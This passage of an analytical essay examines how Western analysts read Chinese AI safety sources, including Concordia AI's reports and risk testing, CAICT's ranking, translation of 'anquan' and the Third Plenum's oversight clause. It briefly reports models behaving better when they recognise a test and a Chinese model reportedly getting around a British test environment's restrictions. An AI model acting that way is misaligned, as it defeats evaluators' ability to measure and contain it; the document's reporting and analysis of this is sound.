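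The number of groups depends heavily on the rule for including them. The October 2023 edition had 13. For May 2024, Concordia AI raised the threshold, dropped five groups for lack of recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, which left 11. It explained these changes and said that interest was growing even though the list was shorter. The increase to 28 groups in 2026 does not necessarily mean that new groups have taken up the subject. If the threshold is still three papers, a fourfold rise in papers will bring more groups over it regardless.

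Concordia has no comparable rule for experts. It selects prominent people who have spoken about frontier risk. This is a sensible way to find out what concerned experts think, but it can't show what share of Chinese experts are concerned. The 2024 section on expert views quotes nobody who dismisses the risk, although Ding had found such people among Chinese AI leaders in 2018.

The same names also recur. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the search company Baidu, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists called for "red lines" AI must not cross and for a minimum share of research money to go to safety. Zhang is also listed among the individual experts who support a minimum, so his opinion appears twice. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge the narrow base, describing "a small but influential group", but in the executive summary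 they write only "Chinese experts".

Some of the quotations are still strong evidence. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned of the "extinction of humanity" in articles for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. He was writing in Chinese for officials, so he can't have been trying to please foreigners. But he is only one scientist, and the officials who read his warning were free to ignore it.

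### What the executive summary leaves out

Many readers look only at the summary. The 2024 edition is a useful test of Concordia's balance because its body contains much that weakens the case for engagement.

| Finding in the body of the report | In the executive summary |
|---|---|
| Top leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier AI safety | Replaced by their interest in large models "while balancing risk prevention" |
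| No new binding rules on frontier AI in six months | Missing |
| Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek had apparently taken little action on frontier risks | Missing |
| Companies' internal safety work was "largely a black box" | Missing |
| Industry associations worked mainly on content and data security | Included |
| Only two of eight AI dialogues with the West focused on frontier safety | Included |
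| Local policies aimed mainly to speed up AI development | Included |

Concordia put the findings missing from its summary in slide headings and section overviews, and a person who reads all 107 slides will come away with a sober view of Chinese companies. The two summary slides report how many papers came out and that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's summit, but omit that leading developers had published no sign of testing for the most serious risks.

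The summary of the October 2023 edition was blunter than that of the 2024 edition. It described Chinese labs' approach to frontier risk as largely passive and noted that regulators were not using their tools against such risks. Concordia AI may have softened the later summary deliberately. A more mundane explanation is that the 2024 edition was an update. Updates tend to report what has changed, so their summaries often leave out continued inaction even when it is the most important fact.

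Concordia AI has since featured unwelcome findings prominently in its newsletter. In the issue that listed CAICT's low ranking of loss of control as a key takeaway, it also listed the findings that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and that China's arms control white paper did not address most ways AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

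### From fact to inference in the newsletter

The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers the periods between editions. Its longer items have a standard form, with paragraphs labelled "Background", "Content" and "Implications". The first two summarize what happened, and the third gives Concordia's interpretation. Separating them is good practice because a sceptical reader can accept the summary and reject the interpretation.

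Concordia AI sometimes includes its own interpretation in the summary, before the "Implications" paragraph. In its 2026 item on threats from AI agents, it explained that a standards body's report dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The body had also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a running system, which Concordia took as "suggesting some concern about loss of human control". That inference is possible but weak, because an engineer who only wants to stop a data leak also needs a way to halt the agent.

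Concordia AI properly hedges other inferences. When Xi told Donald Trump in 2025 that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, Concordia AI wrote that this "may indicate" interest in continuing bilateral talks. It also reported that the American side had not acknowledged discussing AI. The "may" is needed because diplomatic courtesy would explain Xi's remark just as well, but people who repeat the point are likely to leave the word out.

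Some of Concordia AI's interpretations do not flatter Beijing. *AI Safety in China #21* treated Chinese training programmes for developing countries as part of a push for leadership there, a view close to that of a hawkish analyst. The same issue reported that China's legislative plans for 2025 gave no priority to an AI law, though the heading added that the law "remains on the agenda".

Short summaries also give very different sources equal weight. The key takeaways of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* include one bullet point on the Politburo's first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, and another of the same size on a Tongji University scholar who wanted the state to treat existential risks from AI as a matter of national security. A newcomer may take these as equal signs of Chinese concern, although the Politburo meeting matters far more.

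The details often let a reader draw a conclusion other than the obvious one. In its item on TC260's new AI safety working group, Concordia AI quoted the chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, who wanted the group to anticipate frontier risks. It also listed the vice-chairs, who include people from a police research institute and the national team that responds to cyberattacks. Lee could cite that list to argue that security officials will shape the group's work.

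Concordia also takes part in many of the events it covers. *Special Edition*, its summary of the 2025 WAIC, notes that Concordia hosted its own forum there. It delayed *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) partly because its staff were busy with the French AI summit. After its 2026 forum, it published key takeaways from speakers including Zhou Bowen and Yoshua Bengio. Attending these events gives Concordia material that nobody could find online, but it also means that Concordia presents the opinions of speakers it invited as news about the field. Its coverage of government plans at WAIC was cautious, though, and described the 2025 Action Plan's implementation as "unclear".

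### Testing the models themselves

All the evidence so far consists of what people wrote or said, or counts of those statements. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform adds test results. Concordia tests models from Chinese and foreign companies and publishes the results in Chinese and English. A company can't improve its scores through statements alone, whereas it can sign a pledge without changing anything.

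The platform gives each model separate scores for capability and safety. Its Risk Index is meant to reflect both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Early results covered four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Version 2.0, which Concordia launched at WAIC on 19 July 2026, covers 47 models and adds manipulation as a fifth domain. Plotting capability against safety fits the "45-degree line" that Zhou Bowen proposed in 2024, the idea that the two should rise at the same rate.

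According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a LessWrong forum post, the earlier results showed record risk in all four domains. Over a year, the highest Risk Index had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These percentages refer to the "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model has reached so far, which can never fall and which a single badly protected model can raise. Among individual model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed at low risk throughout, while risk for the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined.

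The 2026 results were worse in some respects. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if capability grows faster. But the August figures followed the change to version 2.0, and new tests can move an index even if the models haven't changed, so the severalfold increase is convincing only if Concordia AI also ran the new tests on older models.

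The ranking of companies is better supported, because separate tests produced a similar order. In Concordia's results, the leading American models have stronger safeguards than the Chinese ones. When Adam Gleave of the American research group FAR.AI tried to break through models' safeguards, he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. The Cognitive Revolution, which Anthropic sponsors, adds that most of the gap between the two countries disappears without OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia is based in Beijing, so publishing a ranking in which Chinese models do badly is a sign of independence.

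Test scores can misstate how safe a model is. A model that answers dangerous biology questions in an exam may not be much help to someone in a laboratory. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, as Chinese researchers have reported, which makes their safety scores too high. Chinese regulation applies to the service a company offers the public, where a separate monitor can cut off a conversation, so testing the model alone may make the Chinese service look less safe than it is. But many of the best Chinese models can be downloaded, and people who run them on their own computers do so without the monitor, so a test of the model alone is often more relevant to users outside China.

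## Texts for Chinese readers, texts for foreigners, and the translation between them

Analysts on both sides of the dispute distinguish domestic-facing texts, which address Chinese officials, companies or citizens, from international-facing texts, which address foreign governments, experts or publics and often appear in English. They usually trust the domestic texts more. Gao Wen's warning about human extinction, for example, is stronger evidence because he wrote it in Chinese for officials.

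### Why the audience matters

Texts that give instructions within China create burdens for the officials who issue them and the companies that must comply. A ministry that orders companies to test their models has to find staff to check the results and deal with complaints from the companies and from other ministries that want AI to spread faster. Since January 2026, regulators have been able to fine a network operator up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if it neglects its legal cybersecurity duties and the consequences are especially serious, according to *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* by the law professor Zou Xuegeng (2026). By contrast, a diplomat who tells a foreign audience that AI must be safe gains some goodwill without committing anyone at home to anything in particular.

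But many domestic texts don't instruct anyone either. Chinese officials also write to please their superiors, much as diplomats write to please foreigners, so a domestic text can exaggerate its author's devotion to political security. The best evidence of what officials believe is a text that makes people in China do something they would rather not. Chan (2026) applies this kind of test to climate policy in *How China became climate-pilled*. Chinese policymakers are trying to move away from coal, which China has in abundance, and he infers from this that they really believe in climate change. If they worried only about imported oil and gas, they would burn more coal. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that held back a profitable model because it had failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

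International statements can also have effects within China. Prominent Chinese figures took part in Britain's 2023 summit and signed a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The Carnegie Endowment judged that this "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" in China, though one secondary to economic growth. Foreign governments can also check promises that Chinese officials make abroad. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. If China's next legislative plans still give an AI law no priority, those governments can ask why.

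### Xi's speech and the security minister's essay

Xi Jinping opened WAIC on 17 July 2026 with a speech that made four proposals, one of which was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes the main passages. Xi wanted AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and wanted timely improvements to the measures that prevent loss of control (防范失控). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The literal answer to Lee's question about whose control Xi meant is humankind (人类), though in China the institutions that exercised this control would answer to the Party.

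Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay two months later in a magazine of the CAC. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, reproduced his six risks in this order:

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
2. Cyberattacks: Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of a new stage.
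3. Espionage and leaks, including leaks by Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly: some countries use trade blacklists and closed models to hold others back.
5. Social governance, including opaque algorithms, bias and laws that lag behind the technology.
6. Warfare, in which AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one.

Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen came closest to it under espionage, where he warned that outsiders could take over the device permissions of popular open-source AI agents, but this would put a human attacker in control rather than the AI.

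This essay is Lee's best evidence, and Xi's speech looks like a less serious text for foreign guests by comparison. The contrast may have little to do with audience, because the two men have different jobs and very different ranks. It is more useful to compare what one speaker says to two audiences, or how one text is presented to each.

The first comparison is between Chen's essay and the state-run English press's coverage of it three days later. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) kept his sentence about the threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", which Western sceptics emphasize. It left out the names of the two American models, the phrase "cognitive warfare" and Chen's example of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. A news story has to omit parts of an essay, but these omissions all make the minister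 sound less hostile to the United States, about a week before Xi went to Washington.

Other English-language writers chose the parts of the essay that suited their own subjects. A Straits Times report on loss of control picked out the American models. A column in the same newspaper, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), interpreted Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, the American lawyer Hengesbaugh read the essay as a sign that both countries have reasons to govern AI more strictly. The text gives that reading some support, since Chen also asked for a platform to monitor AI risks and for faster work on specific AI laws.

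The second comparison is between a People's Daily article and a speech by Xi. In June 2026, the newspaper's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* called AI a "key variable" in national security and quoted Xi on the need to guard against its risks to protect the people's interests and national security. A month later, in front of foreign guests, Xi asked countries to oppose the overstretching of "national security" in AI, presumably a complaint about American export controls. People who read only the speech would not learn that the Party's own newspaper readily applies the same concept to AI.

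The speech also mattered inside China. Xinhua published its commentary in Chinese two days later, and on 1 December People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) opened by quoting the speech. Officials who want to work on loss of control can now cite Xi, but his words are general enough to support other projects too. Xinhua's reporters mentioned AI getting out of control, but they described in detail only biased algorithms, information cocoons and misuse of data, and most of the remedies they listed were existing rules. Zou closed an article about face-swapping and voice cloning with Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily.

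*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article of 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal and a leading domestic publication. The article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese institutions raise such dangers only to please foreigners. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. It also came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the editors know that foreign analysts read *Qiushi* closely, so they may have meant it for both Chinese and foreign readers.

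### The scientists' warnings and CAICT's ranking

In 2023, Chinese scientists signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority". In November 2025, two groups working in China reached different conclusions about how urgent the risk was. Concordia AI covered both in the same newsletter.

The first was an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an international forum that the CAC organizes. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led about 40 contributors, who published in Chinese and English. They warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI reasonably concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving this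 discussion.

The other group was at CAICT, which works under the industry ministry. Its 58-page report in Chinese ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | CAICT's example | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already visible in current systems; none named | High | High | Already present |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
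| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not stated | Not stated | Low |

CAICT's researchers therefore agree with the scientists that loss of control would be very severe, but disagree about how much that should count when the event seems unlikely soon. Adding up the ratings, with low as 1 and high as 3, gives the same order. A data leak scores 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and loss of control scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. But a scale that stops at 3 cannot show how much worse extinction is than a leak. If, to use invented figures, loss of control would do a million times as much harm and has one chance in a thousand of happening, while the leak is certain, then the expected harm from loss of control is a thousand times greater. So a scientist could accept every entry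 in CAICT's table and still rank loss of control first.

Counting maturity also lowers the rating of any danger from technology that does not exist yet. Using that criterion is natural for an organization that tests current products. In the same report, CAICT's researchers tested 15 coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Although they rated loss of control "medium to low", they also called for long-term monitoring of it.

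The ranking is good evidence of what a state think tank tells Chinese industry, but weaker evidence of a government position, because the CAC had issued a framework two months earlier that made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The ranking may also be out of date. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. This was far less serious than a permanent loss of control over AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that such a loss is unlikely.

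### "Safety" or "security"

*Anquan* is seldom a problem in compound words, where the word in front of it usually settles the meaning.

| Chinese | Usual English | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 国家安全, 政治安全 | National security, political security | The thing to protect is the state or the regime |
| 网络安全, 数据安全 | Cybersecurity, data security | The main concern is an intruder or a leak |
| 食品安全, 交通安全 | Food safety, traffic safety | The main concern is accidental harm to people |
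| 公共安全 | Public safety or public security | Depends on whether the subject is disasters or policing |
| 安全可控 | Safe (or secure) and controllable | Depends on who is writing and about what |
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety or AI security | The phrase itself leaves it open |

The terms in the last two rows cause most of the translation problems in writing about AI. Foreign technology companies have long known 安全可控 as "secure and controllable", a phrase from Chinese procurement policies that favoured domestic equipment. Xi used the same four characters at WAIC, where "safe and controllable" fits better because he was talking about keeping humans in charge. A translator can choose between "safe" and "secure" only by looking at the surrounding sentences, the author's job and the remedy the author wants. For example, an author who calls for tests of a model's behaviour probably means safety, while one who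 calls for action against hostile forces probably means security.

Sometimes a translator needs both "safe" and "security" in one text. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated the opening of Chen's essay. He wrote "security barrier" in the title, but "safe" where Chen repeated the official wish for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. Both choices are right, but a reader of the English can't tell that Chen used the same word in both places.

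The repetition of 安全 can matter to a Chinese argument. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) compares 人工智能安全 with 网络安全 and 数据安全 and describes its risks as more complex. In English this becomes a comparison of AI safety with cybersecurity and data security, which makes AI safety look like a separate field. The Chinese text treats it as the newest of several related fields, which helps explain why people from cybersecurity do so much of the work. Sheehan warns that the ambiguity of *anquan* often blurs different types of extreme risk, but the English terms can be ambiguous too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it still studies loss of control.

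Ding's "safety/security" leaves the reader to decide which meaning applies. It stops an author who favours engagement from using translation to pass off a content rule as AI safety, or a hawkish one from passing off a test for dangerous capabilities as regime security. But the slash can suggest doubt where a Chinese reader would have none. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, one category of tests is "AI-empowered safety/security capabilities". It includes automation by AI agents and almost certainly means using AI to defend computer systems, so "security" alone would be clearer. The slash also presents two options when a Chinese author may have meant a single broad idea. Ding drops it when the rest of the term makes the meaning clear. In the same issue, he reports that 6% of a DeepSeek model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT and Ant Group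 called a "content security risk".

Translators would do better to choose "safety" or "security" where the context allows, and to keep *anquan* where the author leaves the meaning open. Other terms need the same care. The CAC's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents list "operational loss of control" as a risk, but 失控, the Chinese for "loss of control", is also the everyday word for a car that skids, and here it may refer to an agent that deletes the wrong files. *Qiushi*'s term for an intelligence explosion, 智能爆发, is also disputed, since some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst".

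### The company pledge and the content standard

The companies' December 2024 pledge is titled 人工智能安全承诺, "AI *anquan* commitments". Its English wording is "safety and security", where the "and", unlike Ding's slash, means that both senses apply. Singer saw the pledge as a sign of convergence.

Colville's reply for the China Media Project relies on the content standard that regulators released in March 2025. Work on the standard had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed the pledge. Both documents call for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under the standard, this involves the question bank on 31 "main *anquan* risks", which lists "core socialist values" first. A set of sample questions, which a body involved in the drafting helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and some academic research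 as possible "terrorism and extremism". Colville infers that the companies understood their pledge in the same way.

He is right about what Chinese law enforces, because a company that breaks the pledge faces no penalty comparable to a blocked launch. His case would be stronger if he had mentioned the long-term risks, which the drafters dropped from the standard when it was about to become costly for companies.

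Colville's inference about the pledge is weaker. It relies on the word *anquan* appearing in both documents, and he begins by observing that such terms are fuzzy everywhere. A company that helps write content rules can still mean something else when it promises to test for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu, for example, was according to Lee the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge made in Seoul in 2024. Yet when Colville asked its model about democratization in Taiwan, the answer was that no such process had taken place. Zhipu appears to work with both meanings of *anquan*. The sample questions also need some caution, because they supplement the standard and are not part of it, and the standard itself covers ordinary concerns such as bias and privacy.

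The best reply to Colville is that the CAC, the regulator that enforces political content rules, has also addressed loss of control. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website said its new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the newest framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. Colville wrote before the later editions, but the first was already available.

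The framework is voluntary, however, and the Carnegie Endowment presents the 2025 edition as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which is a narrower claim than a prediction of what Chinese leaders or companies will do. The pledge was not enough to support Singer's claim of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers. Companies often sign statements that resemble those of their foreign competitors, and the similarity may show only that the drafters had read the foreign ones. The signatories' later actions would be better evidence, and it is not encouraging that few Chinese models have published safety results.

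Sheehan and Colville disagree less about the meaning of *anquan* than their dispute implies. In an interview with Colville for the China Media Project, Sheehan said that the Party's earlier talk of AI *anquan* had mostly concerned ideology, political stability and content. He argued that the meaning had begun to widen in 2024, but he did not claim that the old meaning had disappeared. Both could therefore accept that *anquan* now covers loss of control as well as censorship, and that only the censorship is strictly enforced.

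They would find it harder to agree with Jack Clark that China and Western developers worry about the same risks. Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who lists among AI's catastrophic risks that authoritarian governments could use it to shape public opinion. The content standard requires companies to build controls that make this easier, though Chinese regulators regard those controls as a safeguard.

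### The Association's two names

The body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes also has different names in English and Chinese. In English it is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The body puts safety first for foreign readers and development first for Chinese officials, but this difference is weak evidence about priorities. "Development and security" (发展和安全) is a fixed phrase in Party language, and writers keep that order even when their subject is risk. Zou uses it throughout an article in favour of stricter rules. Reversing the order in Chinese would have looked odd, or like a criticism of the Party line. In English, putting safety first made the body easier to recognize as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, which is how Concordia AI introduced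 it.

The other difference, between "association" and "research network", is more informative. An association sounds like a single organization with members, staff and perhaps some authority, while a research network can be a looser arrangement among existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment found that the founders wanted a body that could join foreign discussions of frontier risk and also fit China's domestic politics, and the two names suit those two purposes. A foreign official who knows only the English name might expect the Association to test models or speak for regulators, neither of which the Chinese name implies.

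## What a single sentence in a Party document can show

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a reform programme of about 22,000 Chinese characters. In one 12-character clause, it promised to establish a system for overseeing AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Some Western analysts took this clause as a sign that fear of catastrophic AI had reached Xi Jinping. Others discussed what the programme said about AI without mentioning the clause, and concluded that Beijing cared mostly about online content.

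### Why analysts weigh single lines

The Third Plenum, a meeting usually held once every five years, adopted the programme as its decision. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi described how he led the drafting group, with three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee as deputies. Over about seven months, the group collected 1,911 suggestions from officials, companies and scholars and made 221 revisions. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts three times and the full Politburo twice.

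A clause that survives all this probably had a backer and no determined opponent. An official who wants staff or money for AI oversight can then cite the Central Committee, and scholars cite the clause too. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), a journal article from January 2025, is based on the phrase. It presents the oversight system partly as a way to remove institutional constraints and release new economic growth, which few Western readers of the clause would have guessed.

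The Party also watches how people interpret such documents. Hu Xijin, a well-known nationalist commentator, stopped posting online for months after he interpreted the decision in a way the China Media Project called apparently unsanctioned. Chinese experts who explain a sentence from such a document in public therefore have good reason to stay close to the official interpretation.

But drafting by committee makes a line harder to interpret. Outsiders don't know who proposed the AI clause or what they meant by it, and its vague wording may be a compromise between ministries with different aims. The clause is also one of about 300 reform measures in the decision, so Xi's role as chief drafter is weak evidence that he gave it much thought.

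### Four translations of the clause

| Translator | English wording |
|---|---|
| CPC Central Committee, official version | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Sheehan | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| BNN Bloomberg | "Will set up AI security supervision system" |
| Zhang and Li's journal | "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" |

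Sheehan's version is closer to the Chinese than the official one. 监管 is the ordinary word for what regulators do to banks or drug makers, and "oversight" makes it sound milder. Translators also differed on *anquan*. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) uses "security", as does the English title of Zhang and Li's article.

Concordia AI pointed out that the official translators chose "safety" here, although they had used "security" in some earlier documents. This is modest evidence for the safety reading, because Party translators are careful. But Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, which uses *anquan* twice in the same sentence. The translators rendered the first use, about networks, as "cybersecurity" and the second as "the safety of artificial intelligence".

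### Sheehan's argument, step by step

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the fullest interpretation of the clause. It starts from the clause's position in the decision's section on national security, under the heading of public security governance. The same passage covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety, so Sheehan inferred that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, similar to industrial disasters or epidemics.

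This is the strongest step in his argument, because none of those neighbouring items concerns political speech. But the item closest to the clause, in the same sentence, is cybersecurity, which Sheehan passed over as vague. If the drafters thought of AI safety as an extension of cybersecurity, they may have had hacking and data leaks in mind. Even if they meant disasters, they may not have meant loss of control, since an AI system that causes a blackout by mistake also threatens public safety.

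Sheehan also noted that the decision deals with generative AI elsewhere, in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion. He concluded that "we can say with confidence" the safety clause is not about AI-generated content. The separate passage makes this likely, but "with confidence" is too strong, because the drafters could have addressed the same worry in two places.

Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, had also provided contrary evidence two weeks earlier, in a Xinhua interview about what the decision meant for cyberspace. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and in the same point promised to prevent fake information, which is a content problem, as well as leaks of personal information and intellectual property violations. Zhuang may have been explaining the cyberspace passage rather than the safety clause,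 but his agency already regulates generative AI, so his understanding of "safety" matters.

Sheehan then turned to an official Party explainer, which mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that worry Western researchers. Sheehan reported this even though it weakened his case. The explainer deserves considerable weight because the Party publishes such guides to tell officials how to carry out a decision. Publishers under the Party's propaganda and organization departments compiled one of these guides, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, which CSIS's Interpret: China has translated in part.

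The last piece of evidence was an opinion article in People's Daily that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Its wording is the closest to that of Western AI safety, but it is the weakest support for Sheehan's reading because an opinion article carries less authority than an official explainer. "Frontier safety technology" may also mean cutting-edge safety technology rather than safety technology for frontier AI.

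Sheehan's conclusions were cautious. He called the clause "brief, but potentially consequential" and the commentary a "mixed picture". He wrote that it was still unclear "exactly which risks the CCP has in mind" and what measures it would take. He also quoted "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a saying common among Chinese policy advisers.

### How the claim grew stronger

Sheehan himself made the bold version of the claim, without the caveats, before he wrote his more careful article. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* quotes his online thread from July, in which he called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that AI safety concerns had reached the top leadership, and added, "Big deal, imho."

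The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) described the plenum as Xi's "clearest signal yet" on the subject. It came out shortly before Sheehan's article, so the claim cannot have come from there. Its writers may have seen the thread or reached the same view independently. Sheehan had written about the leadership, while The Economist attributed the signal to Xi personally.

The Economist also quoted a Party study guide that urged officials to abandon "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". In her 2024 talk, Ng said that Xi and other members of the Standing Committee had co-edited the study materials. That gives the guide authority, but it does not mean Xi wrote the passage. Party leaders also warn against sacrificing safety for growth in many other fields, including mining.

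In September, Colville (2024) interviewed Sheehan for the China Media Project's *How China Thinks About AI Safety*. Sheehan said this was the first time such a high-level document had referred directly to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content. Asked how well the top leaders understood AI, he replied, "We don't really know." Yet the summary above the interview described officials as "coming to terms with its existential capabilities".

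Another article by the China Media Project linked the clause to the AI Safety Governance Framework that TC260 published that month, and in places treated the framework as the promised oversight system, though it warned that the framework was "a roadmap — or even a wishlist" and not binding law. The link is doubtful because, according to Concordia AI, TC260 published the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had introduced nine months before the plenum.

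In January 2025 Concordia AI wrote that the plenum's call for oversight "will certainly be implemented", though it was unclear how. The State Council's 2017 AI plan already had a heading, 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, that called for an AI *anquan* "supervision and evaluation system". The text below it is about national security, secrecy, monitoring and early warning. The Central Committee was still asking for such a system seven years later, which is some reason to doubt the word "certainly". The earlier heading also qualifies Sheehan's "first time", because the phrase was not new. But the Central Committee outranks the State Council, and it had placed the phrase among threats to public safety.

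### The analysts who read a different sentence

The decision's other sentence on governing AI reads, in the official English, "We will improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence." From this sentence, Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a report for the firm's clients, concluded that Beijing still viewed AI governance "from a content-centric lens". In Interconnected's *WSJ, Odd Lots Podcast, Third Plenum on GenAI*, Kevin Xu pointed out that generative AI appeared only once, in the section on culture. He wrote that this "clearly indicates" that the government saw it as a threat to manage rather than a source of mass productivity.

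Neither discussed the safety clause, so their readers would not have known that the decision contained evidence for another view. Hutong Research was still a good guide to what regulators would enforce. Xu's inference held up less well, because thirteen months later the State Council's "AI+" policy set out to put AI agents and smart devices to use across the economy. The Party had probably not finished its AI policy in July 2024, and one mention in a document that covered subjects from pensions to the armed forces was too little to show what that policy would be.

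### What happened to the promise

The next important text came from a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. According to Xinhua, the session was about strengthening both the development and regulation of AI, and Xi devoted much of his speech to chips, basic software and self-reliance. He also called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Concordia AI noted that few texts from the top leadership had been so concrete about managing AI's dangers, and that the plenum's clause had been vaguer.

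The wording supports Sheehan's case more than Concordia noted. The plenum decision called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety, a few words before the AI clause. Nine months later Xi used similar terms for AI, which suggests that the leadership put AI in the same category as epidemics and other emergencies.

Other specialists emphasized different parts of the session. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought the leadership expected to compete with the United States by adopting AI rather than by racing to artificial general intelligence. ChinaTalk wrote that Xi's comments "hit many familiar notes" from Chinese policy since 2018. The Carnegie Endowment thought the speech might show that the experts in CnAISDA, the safety association, were influencing the leadership. That is possible, since the association had launched two months earlier, but Xi's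 officials could equally have been developing the plenum's clause without its help.

In March 2026 the same three measures appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The plan calls for managing risk over the whole life of an AI system, strengthening algorithm registration and improving security assessments. But the only concrete risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It also repeatedly mentions AI's effect on jobs.

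Concordia AI writes in a heading that AI safety has entered a Five-Year Plan "for the first time", but says a few paragraphs later that the previous plan had briefly mentioned AI safety technology. The heading is wrong if taken literally, although the new plan contains much more on the subject.

At the same annual meetings, officials presented work reports that moved slightly in the same direction. The government's report called for "improving AI governance", the first such language in that series. The state planning commission promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The legislature's leaders again promised only more "legislative research" on AI, though this time the subject had a sentence to itself. Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was close. In September 2024 Sheehan guessed that the text of such a law was at least two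 years away, and so far he has been right.

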